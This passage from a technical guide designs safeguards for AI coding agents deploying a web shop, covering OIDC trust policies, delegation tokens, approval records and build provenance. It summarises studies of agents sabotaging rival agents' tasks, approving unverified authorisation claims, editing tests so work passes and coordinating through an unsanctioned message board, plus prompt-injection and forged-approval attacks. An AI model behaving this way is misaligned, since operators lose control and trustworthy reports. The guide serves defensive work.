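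Step 4 would have exposed the remaining two faults. To write down how to undo a volume deletion, someone would have had to read Railway's documentation and ask whether the dashboard's delay applied to the API. Crane later found that the documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Comparing logs (step 5) would probably have found nothing, because there is no sign that anyone had used the token this way before.

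### Replacing stored tokens

A worker can't find a token in a file if no file contains one. With OpenID Connect (OIDC) federation, the deployer proves its identity each time it deploys and receives a credential that soon expires. Suppose the web shop runs on AWS and its executor is a job on GitHub Actions. The exchange works like this:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed document made up of claims. These are statements about the job, such as its repository, its branch and the workflow file it is running.
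2. The job sends the identity token to AWS and names the role it wants. A role is a set of permissions, such as replacing the checkout service in production.
3. AWS checks GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the role's trust policy, a list of conditions that the shop wrote in advance.
4. If every condition matches, AWS returns a temporary credential with that role's permissions.

AWS's shortest session is 15 minutes, and request 412 needs only ten. The shop should have separate roles for staging and production, so that a credential for one doesn't work in the other. Even a deployer with short-lived credentials should run in its own job. If that job also ran the tests, it would run code that workers wrote, which could take the credential while it was valid.

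Package registries offer the same kind of exchange, called trusted publishing. On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and npm, its JavaScript counterpart, a package's owner registers the repository and workflow file that may publish it. A matching job receives a short-lived credential for the upload. If the shop's checkout service automatically installs new versions of a library that the workers maintain, publishing that library changes production. Setting up trusted publishing doesn't revoke older upload tokens, so the owner has to revoke them separately.

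A deployer that runs inside AWS can use the exchange in the other direction. It asks AWS for a signed identity token and presents it to an outside service, which the operator has to configure to trust that AWS account. AWS's published sample token names the deployer's role and expires after 900 seconds. Some services don't accept these tokens, so the executor still has to store keys for them, and those keys belong in the inventory.

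With federation, an attacker gains nothing by searching for old files, but anyone who can start a job with matching claims gets the credential. A loose trust policy is therefore like giving every worker a copy. GitHub's guide to AWS includes an example with a wildcard that accepts any branch, proposed change or environment in a repository. If the shop copied it, worker 7 could deploy from its own branch. According to BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification*, any member of an organisation who can write to one of its repositories can use a role open to the whole organisation, because they can run any workflow in that repository.

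Some companies left the condition out altogether, creating AWS roles that any GitHub workflow in the world could use, according to Datadog Security Labs research cited by the blog sjramblings. AWS now rejects a new or updated role that trusts GitHub unless the role has a condition on the subject claim, a line of text that identifies the job, according to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*. However, a wildcard also meets that requirement.

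### A set of claims for the web shop

Suppose the shop keeps its deployment steps in deploy.yml, in a separate "deployer" repository that workers can't change. A job in the shop's main repository runs this file and passes it the target environment, either staging or production. The trust policy for the production role sets five conditions. The subject claim, which AWS requires, covers two of them because, for a job that names an environment, the claim consists of the repository and that environment. Each row of the table gives one condition and a request that would meet the other four.

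| Claim | Required value | Request that this claim rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Audience (`aud`) | AWS's token service | An attacker steals an identity token that the deploy job obtained for a package registry and presents it to AWS |
| Repository (first part of `sub`) | The shop's repository, with its permanent number | A worker runs deploy.yml from its own experimental repository |
| Branch (`ref`) | main | Worker 7 runs deploy.yml from the branch with its unmerged voucher change |
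| Environment (second part of `sub`) | production | A staging job asks for the production role |
| Workflow file (`job_workflow_ref`) | deploy.yml on the deployer repository's main branch | A worker gets a new workflow file merged that names production but runs the worker's own commands |

The environment row covers a mix-up like the one at PocketOS, where an agent working on staging reached production. The workflow row closes the first indirect route, which is editing the pipeline. Terrateam, which sells deployment automation, warns that a malicious pull request could otherwise add or change a workflow file and use the same role to steal credentials.

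The repository condition includes a number because someone else can take over a name. GitHub's default subject claim used to identify the owner and repository only by name. If a company gave up a name and someone else registered it, the new owner could obtain identity tokens that the company's cloud account still trusted. GitHub (2026) fixed this by adding permanent identifiers to the subject claim for repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026. Other repositories keep the old format until their owners opt in, so the shop would have to opt in if its repository is older.

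Until recently, AWS trust policies could not easily require both a branch and an environment. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains that the default subject claim includes the branch only if the job doesn't name an environment. A policy that tested this claim for "production" would therefore accept a job from any branch, unless the environment had its own branch rule. In February 2026, AWS began to let trust policies test selected GitHub claims separately (AWS, 2026). GitHub's guide to AWS still says that AWS doesn't support custom claims, so a builder who relies on it may settle for a weaker policy than necessary.

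These claims identify the job but don't describe the change it ships. If the wrong discount formula reaches main and deploy.yml runs there, all five conditions still match. deploy.yml therefore has to check that the reviewer approved this particular request before it calls AWS for a credential. Otherwise, any job on main could run it without approval.

### Branch and environment rules

The branch condition is only useful if workers can't push to main. The shop would therefore make main a protected branch, with rules that ban direct pushes, require passing tests and allow only the deployer's identity to merge.

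A GitHub environment is a named deployment target with its own rules and secrets. The shop can set its production environment to accept jobs only from main and require a person to approve each job before it starts. GitHub recommends adding such rules whenever a trust policy relies on an environment. GitHub enforces the branch rule and AWS enforces its own matching branch condition, so a mistake in one leaves the other in place.

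By default, repository administrators can bypass GitHub's branch rules and force a deployment past an environment's rules. The owner can turn off both bypasses, but an administrator can turn them back on or delete the rules. Administrators can also change the format of the subject claim, but if the trust policy requires an exact value, that would normally stop deployments rather than let extra ones through.

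GitLab, a competing code host, partly solves this problem. Its identity tokens state whether the branch is protected, and AWS lists this claim as one that a trust policy can check. If the policy required a protected branch and an administrator removed the protection, AWS would refuse the next deployment. This wouldn't help if the administrator only weakened the rules and left the branch protected.

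An administrator of the shop's main repository could put a change on main, but deploy.yml would still require the reviewer's approval. An administrator of the deployer's repository could remove that requirement, and an administrator of the AWS account could rewrite the trust policy or create another role. In a small company, one person may well have all three powers. If workers run under that person's account, as Gas Town's do by default, they may be able to use those powers too. The shop should run workers under accounts with no administrator rights, keep administrators' logins off the workers' machines, and alert a second person whenever someone changes a branch rule, an environment or a trust policy. "Testing the gate before relying on it" covers how to confirm that the workers cannot deploy to production.

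## Checking who is asking and with what authority

When workers can reach production only through the deployer, the deployer needs to know which process sent a request, whom that process is acting for, and whether that party is allowed to request this action before it judges the change.

Request 412 can pass the checks on sender and requester and still fail the check on entitlement. Worker 7 signs the request with its own key, so the deployer knows who sent it. The delegation chain leads back through worker 3 to a pricing manager and a real ticket, which shows who worker 7 is acting for. But the ticket asks only for a correct discount, and the request also deletes a column from the payments database. Suppose the shop lets pricing managers change price rules but lets only the database owner delete payment data. The manager had no authority to order the deletion, so could not have passed that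 authority on to worker 7. The deletion is therefore unauthorised, even though every signature is genuine and nobody has attacked anything.

### When the deployer may do more than the requester

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the confused deputy with a set of permissions, R. Each permission is a pair made up of a party and a resource that the party may access. An agent that accesses a resource for a user is a confused deputy when

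(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

The agent is allowed to access the resource, but the user is not. Their example is a user who asks an agent for every employee's salary. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. If the agent uses that access to answer, the user gets data they could not have gotten from the database directly.

In request 412, the user is the pricing manager, the agent is the deployer and the resource is the voucher column. Each permission should also name an operation, because the manager may be allowed to read the column but not delete it.

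But checking the user's permissions is not enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that passes through a "principal hierarchy" of five layers: the human, the operator who configures the agents, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools.

1. A user asks the main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message containing text that an outsider wrote.
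3. The text requests a side effect, such as a payment.
4. The agent passes the job to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service recognises the caller but can't tell that the instruction came from an email.

Suppose the user is a finance director who is allowed to make payments. The formal condition is then false, and a service that checked only the director's permissions would let the payment through. Siu and colleagues classify this case as indirect prompt injection, where an instruction from an unauthenticated source causes an action that doesn't serve the user's task. Applying that definition requires knowing which text caused the action, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems can only approximate this. A deployer can more easily compare the request with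 what the user delegated for this task, which is usually much less than the user is allowed to do.

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) measured how often agents ignore this difference. Two agents built on the same model were each assigned in writing to prepare one release in a simulated build system. Each agent's role also let it cancel or restart the other's work. Nobody hijacked the agents or told them to interfere. Kanchi varied whether the agents were competing, whether their list of possible actions included interfering, and whether the list stated the consequence.

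When all three conditions were present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. When the list left out the action, none of them interfered, although the tool was still available. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, declined the same opportunity in all 100 runs. Newer models may respect assignments better, but the build system would have accepted interference from any of them.

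Kanchi tested two defences in a second simulation, where agents handled security incidents. A fixed rule that compared each action with the written assignments blocked every attempt to interfere, and so did a model acting as judge. But agents were allowed to set the severity of their own incidents, so an agent could still delay its rival by exaggerating. A worker could mislead a deployer in the same way by marking its own request urgent, so the deployer should take the priority from the ticket.

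### Why language models lose track of authority

Like Hardy's compiler, a language model can lose track of whose authority it is using, because it receives policy and untrusted text in one stream. Surapani and colleagues add that the model's decision depends on wording and chance, and that the authority behind a request is spread across several people, agents and services.

Agents also summarise work for one another, and a summary can keep a claim but drop the doubt attached to it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, asked models to approve or refuse 40 actions that were acceptable only with verified authorisation, such as pushing an urgent fix to production outside the normal change window. In one version of the test, the models received a note in which a planning agent claimed that the action was authorised, with the claim marked as unverified. When Hu removed the attribution and the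 marking but kept the claim, approvals rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B.

The marking had little effect on some models. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions when the note contained no claim about authorisation, and 99% when it contained one marked as unverified.

Hu then had one model summarise the marked note and another compress it for storage. With the original note, three reviewing models approved at most 5% of the risky actions. After the two handoffs, they approved between 57% and 81%. A better summariser preserved the warning in 98% of cases, but the two models tested with it still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. In typical summaries, the authorisation came first and the warning came at the end, no longer clearly attached to it. Instructing models to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but it made Llama refuse many legitimate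 requests.

Most of these models are small, and a current frontier model may do better. But two commercially hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, also approved far more once the marking was gone. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, but has not built such a system.

A model may be more likely to carry out a harmful task if it is told that somebody has already checked the task. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model plan harmful tasks and asked another to carry them out. They tested a GPT model and a DeepSeek model in the second role. Each complied 60% of the time when told that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. When told to evaluate the task independently, the GPT model complied 13% of the time and the DeepSeek model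 23%.

Most of that drop may come from the added caution rather than the missing approval. A neutral instruction raised the GPT model's compliance to 70% and lowered DeepSeek's to 47%. In the main experiment, no effect of approval wording was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, leaving phrases such as "already approved" out of the reviewer's instructions does no harm.

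### What stops a forged approval

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reviewer is completely compromised. In their system, one agent researched a task, a "validator" approved or refused it, and a program carried it out on a database of emails. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each. To simulate the compromise, they replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals and held the key for signing them.

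When the validator's approval was the only check, every unsafe task ran. The team then added two checks before execution. The program required a signed, single-use token tied to the task, and it separately looked up whether a written policy allowed the action. With both in place, no unsafe task ran, even though the validator still approved all of them.

When the team tested the two checks separately, the policy lookup stopped every attack, while the token stopped none because the attacker could sign a valid one. A signature still protects against attackers who don't have the key, but it proves only that someone with the key signed the approval. The deployer therefore has to check the action against a policy that the reviewer cannot change.

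The perfect score in the main test is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy was a copy of the labels the team used to grade the tasks and could hardly fail. A hand-written list of permitted actions did equally well, but the same team had written the tasks. The more useful result is that the policy lookup still worked when the attacker had the signing key.

In a weaker attack, the team left the real validator in place and put a forged approval in a document that the research agent retrieved. The validator didn't approve any unsafe tasks, but the forgery caused it to refuse between 49% and 59% of the harmless ones. An attacker could use this to block harmless deployments.

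When another model removed claims of prior approval before the validator read the text, false denials fell from 49% to 7%. The validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy lookup blocked them. The forged claims were easy to spot, and a subtler attacker might get more past both models. A deployer should ignore claims of approval in free text and look up approvals in its own records.

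### Worker identities and request forms

Each worker needs its own key, and the deployer should identify the sender from that key, ignoring any name in the message. Surapani and colleagues compare what different credentials prove. An ordinary API key proves only that the sender has a copy of it. A workload identity, which the hosting platform issues to a running process, proves which process is calling but not whom it is working for. It also can't show whether an attacker's text is steering the model, because a hijacked worker keeps its identity. Workers that share a user account may be able to read one another's keys, so they need separate accounts or containers.

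Common frameworks for building groups of agents leave these checks to the developer. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three limited a hijacked agent to the authority delegated to it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, covered part of the problem. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells such controls, but they note that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

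Official guidance is still developing. Safin and colleagues note that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes giving an agent more permission than it needs among the main risks of language-model applications. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), identifies agent identity standards as a gap for researchers and standards bodies to fill. It distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that cross organisational boundaries. The web shop governs all its agents, so it can issue their identities without waiting for a common standard. If it accepted requests from a supplier's agents, it would have to agree with the supplier on what those agents' identities mean.

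Once the deployer knows who sent a request, it should take the request as a form with fixed fields and check the source of each field as carefully as its contents.

| Field | Where the deployer gets it |
|---|---|
| Sender | The key that authenticated the connection |
| Requester | A signed delegation token |
| Service, table and operation | The worker, choosing from a fixed list |
| Approval and priority | The ticket system, in fields that workers cannot edit |
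| Explanation | The worker, as free text that only the reviewer uses |

This follows Hu's recommendation by keeping the approval out of the text that agents summarise. The executor can also compare the fields with its rules without interpreting prose. But the code may not match the fields. Worker 7 could select "add two columns" and attach a database change that also deletes one. The executor can prevent this mismatch by generating the database command from the form. It can't generate a discount formula that way, so the reviewer still has to read the code, including any persuasive text that comes with it ("Judging whether a change is safe to ship").

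### Token exchange for request 412

The delegation token in the form can come from OAuth, a widely used set of standards for letting one program act for a person on another service. An extension called token exchange, RFC 8693, lets a process trade a token for a new one that records whom it is acting for. The subject claim (`sub`) names the person whose authority is being used, and the actor claim (`act`) names the process using it. For request 412, with worker 3 as the planner, the exchange could work like this:

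1. The pricing manager logs in and files the ticket. The shop's token service issues a token with the manager as its subject, limited to this ticket.
2. Worker 3 sends the service that token along with proof of its own identity. It receives a new token that still has the manager as the subject and adds worker 3 as the actor.
3. Worker 3 gives the database work to worker 7, which exchanges worker 3's token in the same way. The new token has worker 7 as the current actor and worker 3 nested inside as the previous one.
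4. Worker 7 attaches its token to request 412. The deployer checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, and confirms that the current actor matches the key on the connection.

The main claims in worker 7's token would be:

```json
{
  "sub": "pricing-manager",
  "aud": "deployer",
  "scope": "ticket-412",
  "act": {
    "sub": "worker-7",
    "act": { "sub": "worker-3" }
  }
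}
```

The standard also allows tokens with no actor claim. The deployer should refuse these, because they would make worker 7 look exactly like the manager. Under the standard, a service bases its access decision on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are nested in the token only for information, so the shop can't rely on standard software to refuse requests that passed through worker 3 earlier.

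If the token service is sound, the token proves that the manager's authority passed through these workers in this order. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that token exchange records the delegation chain but only partly supports narrowing the authority passed along it. It doesn't tie a token to its holder or pass a revocation down the chain. The shop has to add these protections itself.

### Authority that can only narrow

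A worker should be able to pass on some or all of its authority but never more. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that applies this rule whenever an agent delegates work. The broker issues a new token, which can carry fewer permissions than the delegating agent has but none that it lacks, and ties the token to the receiving agent's key.

In a simulation of 2,000 delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when the agents shared an ordinary token. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5. This reduction follows almost directly from the design, since each token covered only the assigned subtask. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. However, an attacker who could present another agent's identity could use a token stolen from that agent, so narrow tokens don't replace separate accounts.

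Kanchi argues that permissions this specific are unachievable at scale because organisations reassign work far faster than they update access rules. Deciding what each task requires is harder than running the checks, which took the broker about 2.6 microseconds each. With 33 requests a day, the shop could write a template for each type of ticket. A model could instead work out the permissions from the ticket's text, but then anyone who can edit the ticket might be able to widen them.

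The template for a price correction might let a worker replace the checkout service and add columns to the voucher table. Passing the manager's authority from worker to worker can never extend it to deleting the old column. The database owner would have to grant that permission separately. Worker 7 could split request 412 so that the shop can ship the new formula and columns immediately and delete the old column once the owner approves.

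Narrowing doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions that remain, so a hijacked worker 7 could still request a harmful version of the checkout service.

### Withdrawing authority during a task

A token can remain valid after the reason for issuing it is gone. Suppose the manager cancels the ticket at noon, but worker 7's token is valid until one o'clock. If the deployer checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will accept request 412 at half past twelve. The deployer should also check with the token service and the ticket system just before acting, and refuse the request if either fails to respond.

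Surapani and colleagues list other reasons to revoke an agent's authority, including the completion of its task, a change to its model or instructions, and signs of prompt injection. Revoking a token has to revoke every token derived from it too. If the shop discovers that an attacker has hijacked worker 3, it should also block requests that rely on authority worker 3 passed to worker 7. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does this by refusing any token whose parent has been revoked.

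Even with short-lived deploy credentials, the executor should check more than once during a long task. Copying the voucher codes might take 20 minutes, so it should check again before it deletes the old column, because revoking a token afterward can't restore the column. Even this second check can miss a problem, since a token may still be valid only because nobody has noticed a reason to revoke it.

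If a ticket waits three days for a free worker, the manager's original token will probably have expired. The shop could issue longer-lived tokens, but it is safer to keep the manager's grant in the ticket system and issue a new token when work begins, if the ticket is still open.

### Whether the manager wanted this change

A request can pass all of these checks and still contain a change the manager didn't want. The chain shows how authority passed from the manager to worker 7, but not whether the workers understood the ticket. As Surapani and colleagues explain, a person usually states a goal and the model works out the operations. If worker 3 misunderstood the discount rule, worker 7 could implement the wrong rule and still have a valid delegation chain.

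Asking other workers to confirm the change adds little if they all rely on worker 3's summary. If each of five workers wrongly confirms a bad request 20% of the time and they judge independently, all five will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If they all rely on the same summary, the chance could be close to 20%. Running workers on separate machines doesn't guarantee independence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board around the time of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

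The manager can provide better evidence by confirming the result. Surapani and colleagues warn that a bare "Allow this action?" prompt is of little use, and recommend showing the person the exact operation, the sources that influenced it, and options to narrow or refuse it. A pricing manager may not be able to assess a database change but can check an example, such as a €100 basket with a €10 code followed by a 20% code, which currently costs €70 and would cost €72 after the fix.

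The shop could limit the number of confirmations by asking the manager to confirm only changes that affect prices, and the database owner only those that delete data. Each confirmation should name the artifact's digest, so that a worker can't get approval for one version and then have the deployer ship another.

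## Checking that what ships is what was tested and reviewed

The digest in the manager's confirmation identifies an artifact but doesn't show where it came from. A build could charge the correct €72 for the example basket and still contain code that nobody reviewed. The deployer therefore has to confirm that the artifact was built from the reviewed source code and that production runs that artifact. An ordinary program can do this by comparing records, so the executor should do it.

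### Eight checks, cheapest first

Suppose worker 7 has split request 412, so that it now ships only the new formula and the two new columns, and the deletion waits for the database owner. Because only the deployer can merge into main, the reviewer reads the code before the merge. The build system then builds the merged commit, and worker 7 adds the artifact's digest to the request. The executor makes these checks in order:

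| Check | Record the executor consults | Who can write to that record |
|---|---|---|
| The request is well formed | The request, compared with a fixed format | The worker writes the request, but only the deployer's administrators can change the format |
| The policy permits this action in this environment | The policy file in the deployer's repository | The deployer's administrators, with a second person's approval |
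| The commit is on main | The code host's history of the branch | The deployer's identity, which alone can merge |
| The tests passed | The test result for this commit | The protected test job |
| The required reviews are present | The deployer's decision log and the ticket system | The deployer, and the people whose approval the policy requires |
| The trusted builder made the artifact from this commit | The provenance | The build system's signing service |
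| Every dependency has a fixed, approved digest | The lockfile, compared with a list of approved digests | The worker writes the lockfile, but only the deployer can extend the list |
| Someone can undo the database change | The migration plan and the backup service's log | The worker writes the plan, but only the backup service writes the log |

A request has to pass all eight checks, so their order affects only how long checking takes. Checking the format takes a fraction of a second, while confirming that a backup of the payments database can be restored might take an hour.

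The rule behind the last column is that a worker must not be able to write the evidence that clears its own request. Workers write the request, the lockfile and the migration plan, but the executor treats these as claims and checks them against something the worker can't change. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, adds that each source should count only for the facts it can establish. For example, a test job can report that tests passed but can't supply a person's approval. Koch's paper proposes a design and doesn't measure how well it works in production.

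The rule also covers the values the executor expects to find. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering, describes an attacker who edits the verifier's settings to accept a second source repository and then builds malicious code from it. SLSA's remedy is to require authorisation, such as two people's approval, for any change to those settings. SLSA also warns that someone who controls a robot account as well as their own can approve their own work.

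A review should count only for the version that the reviewer read. Under SLSA's *Source* requirements, any further edit needs review too. But merging can combine an approved change with other changes in a new commit that nobody has read. If the shop merged in batches, as Gas Town's Refinery does, the code host would have to confirm that the result contained exactly the approved changes. At 33 requests a day, the shop can instead merge one change at a time and test each result.

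Exceptions to the review requirement are risky. SLSA gives the example of a project that lets documentation files skip review, so an attacker submits a malicious program named "help.md".

The dependency check uses the lockfile, which lists the exact version and digest of each package the build needs. Fixed digests stop the build from silently pulling in a newer version, but the "diagnostics" package that steals card numbers would have a fixed digest too, so the executor also needs a list of approved packages.

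Adding columns is easy to undo while the old column still exists. But if the shop goes back to the previous version, that version will look for voucher codes in the old column and miss any that customers entered since the release. The new version should write codes to both the old and new columns until the old column is deleted. Before that deletion, the executor should require a recent backup that someone has restored and that the deploy credential can't delete.

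### Tests that the worker has edited

Suppose worker 7's new formula still charges €70 for the example basket, so a test that expects €72 fails. Worker 7 can make the test pass by correcting the formula or by editing the test to expect €70, and the test result is the same either way.

The test job should therefore run a protected test suite from the deployer's repository. The test settings and test runner should come from there too, or a worker could change the settings to skip a test. The worker's own tests can still run and may find bugs, but they don't count towards approval.

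If the code under test runs in the same process as the tests, it could end the run early and report success, even when the test files are protected. The shop can avoid this by running the checkout service in one container and the protected suite in another. The suite sends baskets to the service over the network and checks the prices that come back. SLSA also recommends keeping tests away from the finished artifact, because a compromised package that loads during a test could alter the artifact.

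The protected suite can also block a correct change. If it still tests for the old price of €70, request 412 will fail because it fixes the bug. Somebody other than worker 7 has to approve the new expected price, and the pricing manager has already confirmed the €72 example. The shop can add that example to the suite through a separate request before testing request 412. Koch freezes the acceptance criteria when verification begins, so a change can't weaken the criteria used to check it.

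Workers may also rerun a failing test until it passes once. Koch's rule is that a pass can't cancel a failure for the same claim. A deployer that adopts this rule will refuse some harmless requests because some tests fail at random, so the shop would need to repair those tests or remove them from the required suite.

### What digests, signatures and provenance establish

SHA-256, the usual method for computing digests, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest, but a digest doesn't show who made the file.

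A signature provides part of this check. The build system signs a statement, such as provenance, with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the statement came from a holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since.

Provenance often uses the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software, called attestations. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as containing the name and digest of each artifact it covers, the type of claim, and the claim itself. The same format can carry test results, code reviews and vulnerability scans. An in-toto attestation establishes which artifact a claim is about and who signed it, but not whether the claim is true.

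SLSA's current version, 1.2, grades how hard such claims are to forge. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, possibly without a signature | Mistakes, such as building the wrong commit |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
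| Build L3 | The platform also keeps builds from affecting one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

SLSA's separate Source track covers how the code reached the repository. Source L1 requires version control, and L2 adds a preserved history with signed records of who changed what. L3 requires the code host to enforce the organisation's own rules continuously. L4 requires two trusted persons to agree to every change on a protected branch, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human.

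A shop where a worker writes the code and a model approves it therefore doesn't meet Source L4, however accurate the model is. SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from a review rule, but only if nobody can influence the robot's identity or code on their own. The shop could more plausibly aim for L3 and document the model's review as one of its own rules.

Provenance is useful only if something checks it. Following SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification, the executor would do this for request 412:

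1. Check the signature on the provenance.
2. Compare the digest in the provenance with the digest of the artifact.
3. Confirm that the builder is on the shop's list of trusted builders, and at which level the shop trusts it.
4. Compare the source repository and the build's parameters with the expected values, and refuse any parameter it doesn't recognise.

The executor also has to confirm that the commit in the provenance is the one that passed review. It has to check the build parameters too, because a worker could leave the source untouched and change how the build system treats it. For example, a compiler setting could replace a security check with code that always returns "true".

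### Malicious packages with valid provenance

In six minutes on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). These versions carried valid provenance that named the correct repository, workflow and branch.

SLSA (2026) describes how the attack worked:

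1. An attacker proposed a change from a separate copy of the repository. A badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code as if it belonged to the trusted repository.
2. That code put altered files into a build cache, a store of downloaded packages that makes later builds faster.
3. The genuine release workflow loaded the altered files. The attacker's code was now running inside the release job, where it read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

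The attackers didn't have to forge anything. The provenance accurately recorded which workflow had run, but that workflow was running the attackers' code.

The SLSA project says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build L2, although some reports described the packages as having Build L3 provenance. It also says a platform meeting L3 would have blocked the attack's route through the cache. The project is defending its own specification, but L3 does explicitly forbid one build from planting false entries in another's cache. The misconfigured workflow that let the attackers in is outside SLSA's scope.

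An executor that checked only that the builder, repository and branch were the expected ones would have accepted these packages. It would have refused them if it had also required the build run to succeed, because both runs that published them ended in failure. The shop can easily add this check, although a more careful attacker could let the build finish normally.

A stronger defence for the payments service would be to build the same commit on a second, independent build system and compare the two digests. This works only if building the same source twice produces identical files, which often takes some effort to arrange.

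A properly isolated build will still package a wrong discount formula if the source contains one. An artifact's SLSA level doesn't measure the quality of its code or account for the levels of its dependencies. "Judging whether a change is safe to ship" covers whether the code itself is sound.

### The gap between check and use

All this evidence can be sound when the deployer approves a request but out of date by the time the deployment starts. Suppose the deployer approves deploying "main" at 13:40, when main points to the commit with the voucher fix. At 13:50 it merges a change from worker 2, and main moves to a newer commit. A job that fetches main at 14:00 will also ship worker 2's change, which nobody has approved for release. Security engineers call this a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem.

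*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) reports that some real workflows have this fault. They wait for a reviewer and then fetch whatever the branch name points to.

Approving a single file leaves a similar gap, because a deployment script usually loads other files. Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. In each repository, he chose a file that someone might be asked to approve, such as a deployment workflow, and listed the other files that determined what it did. Of the 542 commits that changed any of these files, 296 (55%) left the approved file untouched, so a check of that file's digest would have missed them.

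Hossen selected repositories in which the approved file relied on others, so the share could be lower elsewhere. He also demonstrated edits to those other files that left the approved file unchanged. In one repository, the edit gave a deployed role permission to write to a storage bucket. In another, it cut the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero.

Coding agents are unreliable at choosing which files to include in an approval record. In Hossen's tests, Codex CLI and Claude Code computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 records, but they sometimes chose different files on different runs of the same task. Two records for a cloud deployment left out every file that described the cloud resources. Hossen concludes that the checker should compute the digest itself and verify the list of files against an independent source.

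The deployer can avoid choosing files by approving an exact commit, which covers everything in the repository. Any later edit then requires a new approval. This would be inconvenient for a permission meant to last for weeks, but it suits a single deployment.

Approving an exact commit still doesn't cover things outside the repository. Another process could change the production database or its security settings after the approval, so *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes checking the live infrastructure again just before acting. For request 412, the executor would confirm that the voucher table's structure hasn't changed since the reviewer approved the request.

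### The approval record for request 412

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues that an approval is worth having only if a compromised agent cannot create one and it covers exactly the action that runs. An approval that names only a tool or a session fails the second condition, because an agent can reuse it for a different action.

When request 412 passes its checks, the executor writes an approval record to a store that neither the workers nor the reviewer can write to. The record has eight fields. The long values below are invented and shortened.

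| Field | Value for request 412 | What the field prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Pricing manager, through workers 3 and 7 | Worker 2 using the approval |
| Commit | `4be1…d07c` | Shipping code that reached main later |
| Artifact digest | `sha256:9f3c…a71e` | Shipping a different build |
| Environment | Production | Using a staging approval in production |
| Action | Replace the checkout service, add two voucher columns and copy the codes into them | Deleting the old column |
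| Policy version | Deployer repository at commit `77ac…19b2` | Relying on rules or protected tests that have since changed |
| Expiry time | 7 October 2026, 14:10 UTC | Starting the release the next day |
| Single-use number | `8d2f…60c4` | Releasing twice on one approval |

The deployment starts at 14:00, and the executor goes through these steps:

1. It finds the record by its single-use number and compares every field with the request.
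2. It checks that the approval hasn't expired, that the policy version is current, and that the ticket is still open.
3. It downloads the artifact and computes the digest from the bytes it received, without relying on a digest supplied by the worker.
4. If the digest matches the record, it marks the number as used and obtains the deploy credential.
5. It tells production to fetch the artifact by digest. A name such as "checkout:latest" would reopen the gap, because someone could point the name at another artifact.

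Suppose someone replaced the artifact after the approval. The record contains `sha256:9f3c…a71e`, but the executor computes `sha256:52b0…e8f9`. It refuses the deployment, logs both values, alerts the operator and never obtains the credential. It can't tell from the digests whether the change is harmless, because any change, whether a corrected typo or an added package that steals card details, produces an unrelated digest.

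Rebuilding unchanged code can cause the same refusal if the build system writes the current time into the artifact. The shop can avoid these false denials by building once, testing that artifact in staging and shipping the same file to production.

The executor has to find all eight values in one record. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) shows why with an example of two approvals given for different versions of a ticket. A checker that examines each claim separately can accept a mixture of genuine claims from both approvals, even though nobody approved the combination. The paper's proposed remedy also uses up the approval in the same operation that makes the change, so two simultaneous requests can't both use it.

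Sometimes production won't reply, and the executor won't know whether the release happened. It can't retry, because the single-use number has already been used. Instead, it should check which digest production is running and ask for a new approval if the old version is still running.

### A hook that checks a change ticket

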